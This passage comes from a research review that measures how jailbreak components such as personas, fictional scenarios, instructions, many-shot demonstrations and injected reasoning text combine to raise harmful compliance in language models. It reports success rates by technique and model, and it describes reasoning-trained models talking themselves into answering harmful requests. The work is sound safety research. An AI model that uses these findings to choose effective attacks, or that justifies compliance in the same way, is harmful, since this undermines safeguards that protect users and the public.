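Either interaction could change sign in the worst case. If only the "other" labels change, the interaction without a persona stays positive, but the one with a persona does not.

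Averaged across the three models, the interaction between scenario and instructions without a persona is +34.0 points. If the labels for the plain request, the scenario alone and the instructions alone were all correct, just over half of the replies labelled harmful for scenario and instructions together would have to be harmless to remove this interaction. With a persona present, relabelling about 3.5% of the replies to the complete prompt would be enough to remove the interaction.

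Errors that large are unlikely if they affect all kinds of prompt equally, but they may affect some kinds more than others. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested a fictional-scenario attack on three open models with 50 requests each. A trained classifier counted none of the 150 cases as successful, while a language model following written criteria counted 56, or 37.3%. The disagreement doesn't show which judge was wrong, but it shows that judges can differ widely on replies to fictional-scenario prompts.

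Chowdhury and colleagues gave their judge the original request and the reply without the surrounding persona, scenario or instructions, so that those components couldn't directly affect its labels. The components could still influence the labels through the style of the reply, for example if the model wrote it as a report or a story. The researchers also had no representative set of human labels to measure the judge's accuracy against.

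### Bundled components

Each component in this experiment is a whole segment of text, and the segments overlap in content. The closing instructions mention simulation, so a prompt labelled "instructions alone" still includes a little scenario framing.

In the earlier check on harmless requests, about 31% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies were harmful with both the security-exercise scenario and the instructions, compared with 39.5% with the instructions alone and 26.7% with the scenario alone. Some of the harmful compliance attributed to the instructions may therefore be a response to the jailbreak text around the request rather than the request itself.

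This can't easily explain the strong positive interaction, at least for this model and wrapper. On harmless requests, combining the scenario and instructions produced less harmful content than the instructions alone. The interaction could be positive there only if plain harmless questions drew harmful replies more than a third of the time. The scenario and instructions seem to reinforce each other only when the prompt contains a harmful request.

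### Differences between wrappers and models

The persona's effect also varies in ways the averages don't show. In a separate run on 258 AdvBench requests, Chowdhury and colleagues tested two of the wrappers with a different judge. The table shows harmful compliance for prompts that used the scenario and instructions, without and with the persona.

| Model | Military setting | Security exercise |
|---|---:|---:|
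| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.5% → 89.9% | 71.7% → 82.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.9% → 79.5% | 82.9% → 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.3% → 86.8% | 92.6% → 88.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.0% → 82.6% | 96.9% → 90.7% |

The persona increased harmful compliance in three of the eight cases and reduced it in five, including all four cases with Qwen models. High starting rates limited how much it could add, but they don't explain the reductions. The length limit may have contributed, since each reply stopped after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model that wrote a longer opening to a report might have been cut off before it gave any harmful help. The average gain of 12 points from adding a persona is a poor guide to its effect with any one model or wrapper.

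Refusal rates also differed between wrappers that contained all three components. In a larger run on 520 AdvBench requests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 0.8% of requests in the academic wrapper and 13.3% in the historical one. Four wrappers are too few to show how often other personas, scenarios or instructions would have the same effects, especially since the same researchers wrote all four.

A model's resistance to one combined attack may also be a poor predictor of its resistance to another. Llama-3.1-8B was among the most robust open models that Tseng and colleagues tested with combinations that followed the 2023 designs. But the wrappers used by Chowdhury and colleagues raised its harmful compliance on AdvBench from 4.5% to 90.1%. The two experiments used different requests and scoring methods, but these differences alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

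The factorial results come from open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The one larger model that Chowdhury and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-70B, was less vulnerable. The complete security-exercise wrapper raised its harmful compliance on AdvBench from 2.5% to 34.2%, while the 8-billion-parameter version reached 82.2% in the separate run. They didn't test the components separately on the larger model, so it isn't known whether scenario and instructions also reinforce each other there.

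## What do demonstrations add, alone and with other components?

Chowdhury and colleagues' eight-way experiment left out demonstrations. These can influence a model because it was trained to predict text and tends to continue patterns. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the company's research for general readers, describes in-context learning as learning from the information in the prompt, with no further training. People use it for ordinary tasks, such as giving a model a few labelled sentences and asking it to label the next one. If the examples show an assistant answering harmful requests, the model may continue the pattern by answering the next harmful request.

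### Examples as evidence

One theory of in-context learning compares it to updating a belief. Before any examples, safety training makes it very unlikely that the model will behave like an assistant that answers harmful requests. Each example of such an assistant is evidence the other way, and the evidence adds up in log-odds:

log-odds of compliance = starting log-odds + evidence from the examples

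In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested this idea mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions as a particular personality, such as a psychopath, would. They also steered the model towards or away from that personality by adding a vector to its internal activations. As the number of examples grew, the probability of a matching answer followed an S-shaped curve, and steering shifted the curve. A formula that added the two effects in log-odds predicted probabilities it hadn't been fitted to, with a correlation of 0.98.

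If an instruction acted like steering, it would look strongly synergistic with examples in percentage points. For a request that succeeds 1% of the time (odds of 1 to 99), examples that multiply the odds by 20 would raise success to about 17%, and an instruction that multiplies them by 10 would raise it to about 9%. Together they would multiply the odds by 200 and raise success to about 67%, while adding the two gains predicts only 25%. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test this with written instructions or harmful requests, so for jailbreaks it remains a prediction.

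Some evidence also comes from models' internal representations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tracked how two small open models represented the same harmful request as they added harmful examples before it. With one example, the representation sat among those of other harmful prompts. It moved steadily away as they added more, and with 16 it sat among those of harmless prompts.

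### Many-shot jailbreaking

A handful of examples was often too few to overcome safety training. In 2023, developers released models that could read much longer prompts, and Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested hundreds of examples in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. On requests for harmful content, such as deception and hateful text, the attack on Claude 2.0 never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256. Success was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, around 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested, including GPT-4, give the harmful answers.

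The growth followed a regular curve. Anil and colleagues measured the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply, which falls as the reply becomes more likely. With *n* examples, its average was

*C* × *n*<sup>−α</sup> + *K*

where *C* sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the model learns from examples and *K* is a floor. This is a power law. Suppose that *K* is zero and α is 0.5, so that four times as many examples halve the quantity. A harmful "yes" with a probability of about 2% after 16 examples would then reach 14% after 64 and 37% after 256. A smooth curve of this kind can therefore look like a sudden failure to someone who only counts successful attacks.

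Harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, also produced power laws. Anil and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack relies on the same ability as ordinary in-context learning, which would make it hard to remove the vulnerability without damaging that ability. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same type of curve on Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer examples.

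More safety training raised *C* but did not reduce α, even when the training data included many-shot attacks. The model refused more often when the prompt contained few harmful examples, but it learned from additional examples as fast as before. An attacker therefore needed a longer prompt but could still succeed.

### Adding other attacks to the examples

Anil and colleagues also combined the examples with two other attacks. One was an instruction about how the reply should begin, which they added to every example and to the final request. It made harmful replies more likely at every prompt length they tested, which is useful to an attacker but doesn't establish synergy.

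Under the power law, even a modest second component can reduce the number of examples an attacker needs. If it halves *C*, and α is again 0.5, the attacker needs a quarter as many to reach the same probability.

The other attack was a string of characters that a computer search had optimised to prevent refusal. It greatly increased the probability of a harmful reply without examples, but had a much smaller effect in longer prompts. Anil and colleagues suspect that the string's effect depends on its position, which changes with each added example. If so, the change in position causes the interference, rather than a conflict between the two methods.

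Demonstrations can also make repeated sampling more efficient. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found that adding demonstrations cut the attempts needed for 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274.

### Length or content?

Adding examples also lengthens a prompt, and the length itself might weaken refusal. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, testing Llama and Qwen models with 50 clearly harmful requests and prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They filled the same length of prompt with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. Success depended mainly on prompt length and much less on the number of examples. On the Llama models, harmless exchanges worked at least as well as harmful ones, and even meaningless text was effective.

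But these prompts also contained an instruction that gave the model a malicious role. When Kim and colleagues varied the instruction in a preliminary test, success with malicious instructions peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. The models largely resisted prompts with a safe instruction until the prompts became very long. The main experiments therefore measure what examples add to a malicious instruction, and can't show that length or harmless text alone would have the same effect.

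Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested examples without a malicious role. They mixed harmful examples, in which the assistant answers a harmful request, with benign ones, in which it answers an ordinary request, and tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests. With the total number of examples fixed, replacing benign examples with harmful ones generally raised compliance in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, but barely changed it in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The first three models therefore learned more from the examples than that the assistant always complies, because that lesson alone would make both types equally effective.

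Dai and Patel then held the number of harmful examples fixed and added benign ones. They fitted this formula, in which *h* and *b* are the numbers of harmful and benign examples:

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(*h* + 1) + β₂ log(*b* + 1)

A negative β₂ means benign examples make the model refuse more. β₂ was −0.18 for Llama and −0.20 for Gemma, so adding 31 benign examples would roughly halve the odds of compliance. It was slightly positive for GPT-OSS-20B, at 0.03, and indistinguishable from zero for OLMo.

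This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' conclusion, because the benign examples made the prompts longer but made Llama and Gemma safer. One possible reason is that the malicious role already tells the model how to behave, so the content of the examples may matter less. The studies also measured different outcomes. Dai and Patel counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance, while Kim and colleagues used a language model to judge whether an attack had succeeded. Settling this would take a factorial experiment that varied the role, the type of example and the prompt length.

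Results from other long prompts also suggest that length alone is not enough to make an attack succeed. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two GPT-OSS models on 100 HarmBench requests. Both stayed comparatively safe at 64,000 tokens when the prompt stated the harmful request openly, but were less safe when they had to piece it together from fragments.

In a long conversation, a model's own replies can become demonstrations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that the share of safe replies fell from nearly all at the start to about 45% by depth 11. Earlier unsafe replies stay in the prompt and may encourage more, although the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the user's continued pressure.

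### Topic, training and order

The variety of the examples may matter too. When Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for deceptive content, examples drawn only from discrimination requests failed, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), which applies the evidence theory to models that also read images, offers the explanation that examples on different topics repeat one another less, so each adds more evidence. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for mixed topics. They suggest that their examples, which came from public datasets, may have been less novel to the models than those Anil and colleagues generated.

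Training also changes how benign examples affect a model. Dai and Patel compared versions of OLMo that its developers had released from several stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, benign examples made the model more likely to answer harmful requests, with a β₂ of +0.09. After the next stage, which trained the model on preferred and rejected replies, the effect disappeared. The comparison covers only one model family and doesn't show what changed inside the model.

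Reordering the same examples had a large effect on compliance in three of the four models. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, just before the request, and much lower when they came first or in the middle. Moving them from first to last raised compliance by about 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo.

Refusal examples may have given weak protection in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* partly because they came before the attack. Adding them at the start of a prompt with 205 harmful examples cut attack success only from 61% to 54%. Warning text cut it to 2%, but the text appeared both before and after the attack, so its position, its content or both could explain the larger drop. Chen and colleagues put a single refusal example after the harmful request and report a substantial fall in attack success.

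Examples can also teach a model their format without making it comply. Dai and Patel started every example reply with the same neutral label. Llama copied the label in 86.9% of its refusals, while Gemma almost never copied it when refusing. A study that checked only for the label would therefore have overestimated how well the examples jailbroke Llama.

### Demonstrations and safety prompts

Developers can also place demonstrations in a prompt that tells the model to be safe. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two such prompts in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. The role prompt describes the model as a safe assistant, and the task prompt says its task is to give safe responses. They used each prompt without demonstrations, with three benign exchanges, and with three examples of the assistant refusing a harmful request. None of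 the demonstrations shows the assistant complying with a harmful request, so the experiment measures how demonstrations interact with the defender's instructions.

The researchers applied six attacks to each of the 520 AdvBench requests. Most of the attacks used a persona or direct instructions. The table gives the percentage of replies across all six attacks that a safety classifier judged safe.

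| Model | No safety prompt | Role prompt | Role + benign | Role + refusals | Task prompt | Task + benign | Task + refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 79.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
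| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 52.0 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

Both safety prompts helped every model when used alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that adding demonstrations strengthens role prompts and weakens task prompts. But their task-prompt averages include Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, which became less safe with every kind of example, and their role-prompt averages leave it out. The next table compares their figures with averages recalculated from the AdvBench results.

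| Average change from adding examples, in points | Role + benign | Role + refusals | Task + benign | Task + refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As reported for AdvBench | +2.0 | +2.2 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Recalculated, all five models | +0.1 | −0.9 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Recalculated, without thinking mode | +1.4 | +2.2 | −7.0 | −6.9 |
| As reported for four datasets together | −0.6 | −0.9 | −3.0 | −4.0 |

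With all five models included, the benefit of adding examples to role prompts disappears. With thinking mode excluded, there is a small benefit, although the reported +2.0 for benign examples still doesn't match the +1.4 from the table. The role prompt had already made those four models between 94.6% and 98.8% safe, so examples had little room to improve them. For Pangu, benign examples cut unsafe replies from 5.1% to 0.8%, which is only 4.3 points but a large proportional reduction.

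The evidence that demonstrations harm task prompts is stronger, but it depends heavily on Qwen-7B, which lost 21.2 points when Wang and colleagues added benign examples. Without Qwen-7B and the thinking model, the average loss across the remaining three models is 2.3 points, and one of them improved.

Across all four datasets, examples lowered safety slightly with role prompts and more with task prompts. The results varied widely, and each of the four average changes was smaller than its standard deviation. At most, these results show that examples lowered safety more with this task prompt than with this role prompt, by about 7 to 9 points on AdvBench and 2 to 3 points across the four datasets.

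The examples were not tested without a safety prompt, as a full factorial design would require, so their interaction with either prompt is unknown. This matters because two models were less safe with the task prompt and benign examples than with no defence. Llama-2-7B fell from 86.5% to 83.0% safe, and Qwen-7B from 79.0% to 75.3%. Perhaps the benign examples make these models less safe whatever prompt comes before them.

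### Does attention explain the difference?

Wang and colleagues use attention dilution to explain why examples harm task prompts. In a language model, attention weights determine how much each earlier token affects the next one, and these weights must add up to 1. They argue that if a task prompt has *L* tokens and the examples have *E*, the prompt's share of attention falls roughly in proportion to *L*/(*L* + *E*). Longer examples would then leave less attention for the safety instruction.

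The role and task safety prompts both come before the examples and are about the same length, so by the same reasoning the examples should dilute both. Wang and colleagues argue that a role benefits from its position at the start, but the task prompt is also at the start. They did not measure attention, and they acknowledge that their explanation is still a hypothesis.

The results don't closely follow the length of the examples either. Wang and colleagues say refusal examples do more harm on average because they are longer, but the refusal example they print is slightly shorter than the benign one. On Qwen3-8B with the task prompt, benign examples raised safety by 4.7 points and refusal examples lowered it by 10.7. Dilution alone can't produce effects in opposite directions. It also can't easily explain why Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B did worse than they did with no safety prompt, since a model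 that completely ignored the instruction should only lose its benefit.

The difference may come from the particular wording, since Wang and colleagues used only one role prompt and one task prompt. Both prompts also tell the model to refuse harmful requests, so the comparison isn't purely between a role and an instruction. Testing several versions of each would show whether the difference holds across wordings. Replacing the examples with neutral text of the same length would show how much of the harm comes from their length.

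## Does asking a model to reason make it more or less likely to refuse?

In the demonstration experiment by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was less safe with thinking mode on than off in every condition. Many people would expect the opposite, since a model that reasons before answering has a chance to notice that a request is harmful. The word "reasoning" is often used for three different things, and separating them makes the evidence easier to follow.

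A reasoning cue is part of the user's prompt, while thinking mode is a setting of the model. Someone other than the model can also put reasoning text where the model's response would normally go, which has very different effects.

### Reasoning text in the prompt

In the largest test of reasoning text, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) added text that imitated a model's reasoning to prompts. They tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on about 22,000 prompts from five collections, including AdvBench, HarmBench and SorryBench. The added text raised the average attack success rate by 2.8 percentage points with thinking and 5.0 points without it.

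The added text also encouraged the model to answer, and a version with stronger encouragement usually worked slightly better. Some of this small effect may therefore come from the encouragement, which is more like a direct instruction than a reasoning cue.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, mainly studied training data, but they also tested a plainer cue, a generic request to think step by step. They fine-tuned four small models on refusals that contained only a refusal statement, only an explanation, or both. They then tested each version with and without the cue on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that contain alarming words. Refusing a harmless request is a false refusal.

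The cue had small and mixed effects on false refusals. With it, the models answered a larger share of harmless requests in eight of the 24 comparisons, a smaller share in twelve and the same share in four. The changes ranged from −8 to +5 percentage points and averaged −0.3. The models' training data had a much larger effect. With the cue, models trained only on explanations answered 65% to 79% of the harmless requests, while the others answered 30% to 55%.

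No model answered more than 4% of the harmful requests when the prompt included the cue. Rates this low could make a real effect hard to detect. If the cue doubled the odds of compliance, a success rate of 2% would rise only to about 4%, whereas a rate of 50% would rise to 67%.

### Reasoning text in the response position

Reasoning text had a much larger effect when placed in the model's own response. Li and colleagues report that it raised average attack success by 34.6 points with thinking and 41.4 points without it. They suggest that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful text from users, but rarely to question harmful text that appears to be their own.

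Under this attack, average attack success was 5.8 points lower with thinking than without. It had risen 6.8 points less with thinking, so it must have started about one point higher. Thinking was therefore slightly less safe initially but gave some protection against a strong attack. However, the two averages include different models, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than from thinking.

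Attack success on AdvBench stayed low for several commercial models. It remained at 0.2% for GPT-5.2, fell from 1.7% to 1.2% for GPT-4o-mini, and rose from 1.9% to 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 2.5% to 7.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Other models were far more vulnerable. Not all of the companies' services handle supplied text the same way, so this comparison tests the services as well as the models. For example, Grok's service returned errors from a separate safety mechanism, while the GPT and Claude models mostly refused directly.

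### Scoring the reasoning or the answer

Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe. If a model discussed harmful details in its reasoning and then refused, the attack would still count as successful. This rule gives thinking models an extra way to fail, because without thinking, a model produces only an answer to score.

The effect is large on SorryBench, which includes both plain harmful requests and versions reworded with 20 jailbreak techniques. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses, without any added reasoning text, from four models that can run with thinking on or off.

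| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on, final answer only | Thinking on, reasoning or answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8 | 11.5 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0 | 13.3 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Average | 9.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 |

Turning on thinking raises the average unsafe rate by 7 points when the reasoning is scored along with the final answer, but by only 1.5 points when the final answer is scored alone. About a third of the responses scored as unsafe with thinking on ended in a safe answer.

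Even the 1.5-point average is misleading, because thinking affected the models in opposite directions. It made final answers less safe by an average of 3.9 points for the three Qwen3 models, but safer by 5.8 points for GLM-4.5-Air. For Qwen3-32B, thinking tripled the unsafe rate under the stricter rule and nearly doubled it when only final answers were counted.

Both rules are useful. Anyone who runs an open model can usually read its reasoning, so harmful details there can help an attacker even if the model then refuses. When a commercial service hides the reasoning, an attacker sees only the answer.

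Judges can also mislabel responses that contain reasoning. Li and colleagues found that their safety classifier slightly over-flagged reasoning that discussed harm before refusing. It labelled one such response "safe" about 80% of the time and split the rest between "controversial" and "unsafe". They took a majority of nine votes for each response, which would nearly always correct a case like that one but wouldn't help where the classifier tends to choose the wrong label.

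The choice of rule also changes the results for added reasoning text. For the same four models with thinking on, placing the stronger text in the prompt raised the unsafe rate for final answers from 10.8% to 11.8%. Placing it in the response raised the combined rate by 21 points, from 16.3% to 37.4%, but raised the rate for final answers by only 6 points, to 17.0%, so most of the measured increase was in unsafe reasoning.

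Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, avoided part of this problem by labelling reasoning and answers separately. They used a different judge and compared four sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off, keeping the weights the same in both modes. This table shows the percentage of unsafe final answers.

| Qwen3 model size (parameters) | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change where both modes gave an answer |
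|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1 | 52.8 | +6.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7 | 40.8 | +9.2 |
| 4 billion | 16.4 | 18.9 | +3.2 |
| 8 billion | 18.3 | 20.0 | +1.7 |

The last column matters because some runs ended without a final answer, and a missing answer is not a refusal. Thinking raised the unsafe rate at every size, and paired tests detected the difference at the three smaller sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model's increase of 1.7 points is close to the 2.7 points in the SorryBench table, although the judges and many of the requests differed. Thinking seems to make harmful answers somewhat more likely with Qwen3, and the scoring rule explains only part of the increase.

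### Where thinking protects a model

Across the two collections that include jailbreak techniques, Li and colleagues found that thinking generally made GLM-4.5-Air, Seed-OSS-36B and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models less vulnerable, but made the Qwen3 models and openPangu-7B more vulnerable.

Thinking protected more models against attacks that put reasoning text in the response position. It lowered attack success by 9.5 to 35.2 points for the two GPT-OSS models. One exception was Ministral-3-14B, which its developer released in separate instruction-following and reasoning versions. The reasoning version was consistently less safe.

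The GPT-OSS comparison is flawed because these models are built to reason, and in at least one case GPT-OSS-20B still reasoned after the researchers tried to make it answer directly. The difference between the two settings may therefore reflect something other than whether the model reasoned.

Li and colleagues argue that reasoning improves safety because the three safest models in their ranking, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, all reason before answering. This argument is weak because the ranking uses each model's worst result under any of the reasoning-text attacks, so it largely measures resistance to text in the response position, where thinking helps most. The models also differ in their training data and in how much safety training they received. In one GPT-OSS example from the paper, the model checks the request against OpenAI's policy as it reasons and concludes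 that it must refuse. The protection may come from training models to reason about policy in this way rather than from reasoning in general.

### Older combined attacks on newer models

The same study retested older jailbreaks on eight models with different sizes and thinking modes. Role play, injected instructions and computer-optimised strings were still the most effective types. One role-play prompt succeeded every time on four models, including Google's Gemma-3-27B, so techniques from 2023 can still work on newer models.

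The retest included two combinations, based on those in *Jailbroken*, that join an encoded request to several direct instructions. On GPT-OSS-20B with thinking on, they raised attack success about fourfold. Li and colleagues report a similar increase on Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking for a group of three encoding methods that included both combinations.

These multiples show that a model that resists most attacks can still have a particular weakness. They aren't evidence of synergy, because the study doesn't compare each combination with all of its parts. Most attacks can also still fail after a fourfold rise from a low success rate.

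### How early the outcome is settled

If reasoning lets a model reconsider whether to refuse, its decision should sometimes change as it thinks. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) looked for such changes in Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly written as jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests. They used the votes of four classifiers to decide whether each final answer was a refusal.

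A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning predicted with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy whether the model would eventually refuse. Guessing would give 50%. A similar classifier given only the first word did little better than chance. The internal state therefore contained information about the eventual refusal before the written reasoning revealed it.

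Many requests are clear enough to settle at once, so being able to predict the outcome early isn't necessarily a fault. A prediction also doesn't show what would happen if the reasoning took a different course. To test that, Ri and colleagues stopped the reasoning partway and generated eight final answers from the same partial text. They measured disagreement among the answers on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (an even split). After only 20% of the reasoning, disagreement was below 0.2 for every model. If disagreement were the same for every partial text, about 95% of the answers from each one would agree.

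Between 15% and 34% of reasoning texts changed direction, from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance or the other way round. Most of these changes, 71% to 92% depending on the model, had no statistically significant effect on the final answer, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of answers were already going the same way. Those that did have an effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested.

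The reasoning still matters, because the first 20% is part of it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that holding the reasoning text fixed made the outcome much more consistent, which shows that the text influences whether the model refuses. In models trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, small differences in the opening sentence could completely determine whether the model refused. The two studies are consistent if the beginning of the reasoning has a large effect on the outcome and the rest mostly follows from it.

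Ri and colleagues also compared each prompt's usual outcome with thinking on and off, using 32 replies for each. Thinking changed the usual outcome for between 3% and 30% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. They describe this as a small fraction, but 30% is a large effect for a single setting.

Thinking did not improve any model's responses to both harmful and harmless prompts. It made Qwen3-8B, OLMo and Phi-4 more likely to answer and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse. The other two studies found the same direction of effect in Qwen3-8B, as did Li and colleagues in GPT-OSS-20B. The results also suggest that some of the protection in GPT-OSS-20B comes from refusing more prompts of both kinds.

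Telling a model to think about safety had a similar drawback. Three defences that insert safety reminders into the reasoning cut the share of harmful prompts that OLMo answered from 70.6% to between 31% and 38%, but they also raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 21.2% to between 44% and 49%. With the reminders, OLMo also changed direction in its reasoning over 60% less often.

These results cover open models of moderate size, and larger ones may make better use of their reasoning. The classifiers only labelled whether a reply was a refusal, so a model that reasoned for longer and gave a less harmful answer without refusing would show no improvement.

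### Reasoning training that weakens refusal

Training a model to reason, which changes its weights in a way that turning thinking on or off does not, can weaken refusal even when none of the training material is harmful. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared reasoning models trained on subjects such as mathematics and code with the models they started from. On 313 harmful requests, the original models had attack success rates below 5%, while the reasoning versions ranged from 60% to 95%. The scoring rule set a low threshold for harm, so some of the answers counted as successful attacks may have been only mildly unsafe.

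Yong and Bach found that, with no jailbreak in the prompt, a model would suppose in its reasoning that the user was a security professional, or that the question was hypothetical, and then answer. In effect, it supplied its own scenario framing. The models could still recognise harm. In more than 85% of these cases, they correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in their reasoning, and when asked directly, they classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe.

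Self-persuasion of this kind appeared in only 20% to 60% of successful attacks, so it can't be the whole explanation. Yong and Bach also measured one model's tendency to comply from its internal activity at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning had begun, and found it much stronger after reasoning training. That is consistent with the early predictions of Ri and colleagues. Training seems to have made the model more willing to answer, and the model then sometimes used its reasoning to justify doing so.

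These increases are also far larger than the 2 to 9 points Latif and colleagues found when they turned on thinking in Qwen3. The experiments used different models and requests, but the gap suggests that how a developer trains a reasoning model matters more than whether the model reasons about a given request.

Not all reasoning training has this result. Latif and colleagues also tested released versions of OLMo 3 on SorryBench. The base model, which had no safety training, gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests. The rate was 35.1% after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone and 25.7% after reinforcement learning on code alone. The full reasoning version, whose training included more stages, gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of requests, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. These last two versions were trained on different data, so reasoning may not explain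 the gap between them.

A small amount of safety training data can restore much of a model's lost safety. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training of a seven-billion-parameter model, which then refused more than 95% of requests on safety tests and kept its reasoning ability. Such models also need to be tested on harmless requests, because they may refuse those more often too. When Ri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 safety-reasoning examples, the share of harmful prompts it answered fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.0% to 45.5%.

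### Reasoning cues with other components

None of these studies combines a reasoning cue with a persona or with demonstrations and reports a success rate for each combination. Chowdhury and colleagues' prompts had no reasoning segment. Wang and colleagues combined demonstrations with thinking mode, not with a reasoning cue. Kim and Kim tested a reasoning cue on its own.

Li and colleagues came closest when they added reasoning text to prompts that already contained role play and other jailbreak techniques, but they report only averages across all the techniques. They also say that text in the response position has strong potential for synergy with other jailbreaks, but they don't give the separate rates needed to test this. Breaking their results down by technique might supply some of these rates.

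In the four models from the SorryBench table, reasoning text in the prompt multiplied the odds of an unsafe final answer by about 1.1. As a rough estimate, if reasoning text and role-play don't interact on the log-odds scale, adding reasoning text would raise a role-play prompt's success rate from 50% to only about 52.5%. An experiment with a few hundred requests could easily miss that change. Turning thinking on roughly doubled the odds for Qwen3-32B, which under the same assumption would raise the success rate from 50% to about 67%. An experiment on reasoning cues therefore needs to test every combination with thinking both on and off, and to score the final answers separately from the reasoning.

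## Does adding more components keep raising success?

Persona, scenario and direct instructions raised harmful compliance far more together than separately. But in the broadest test of whether adding another component always helps, published in May 2026, Bugnot and colleagues found that a second technique usually added nothing or made the attack worse.

### Twelve techniques in 132 pairs

Bugnot and colleagues had a language model rewrite all 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench using each of 12 jailbreak techniques. They sent the results to DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. An attack counted as successful only if one automated judge labelled the reply unsafe and another found that it did what the original request asked. The table gives the success rate of each technique alone.

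| Technique | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fictional scenario | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| False claims about what is acceptable | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Flawed arguments for answering | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| Claims of special privilege | 12.9% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Role play | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Example exchanges | 7.7% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
| Text for the model to complete | 6.7% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
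| Translation | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Encoding | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Paraphrase | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Instructions to disregard earlier rules | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Character scrambling | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 11.9% | 14.8% | 7.0% |

The averages of 7% to 15% overstate how well the typical technique worked, because they include the fictional scenario. Without that scenario, the averages fall to 7.3% for DeepSeek, 9.8% for GPT-3.5 and 3.4% for GPT-4.

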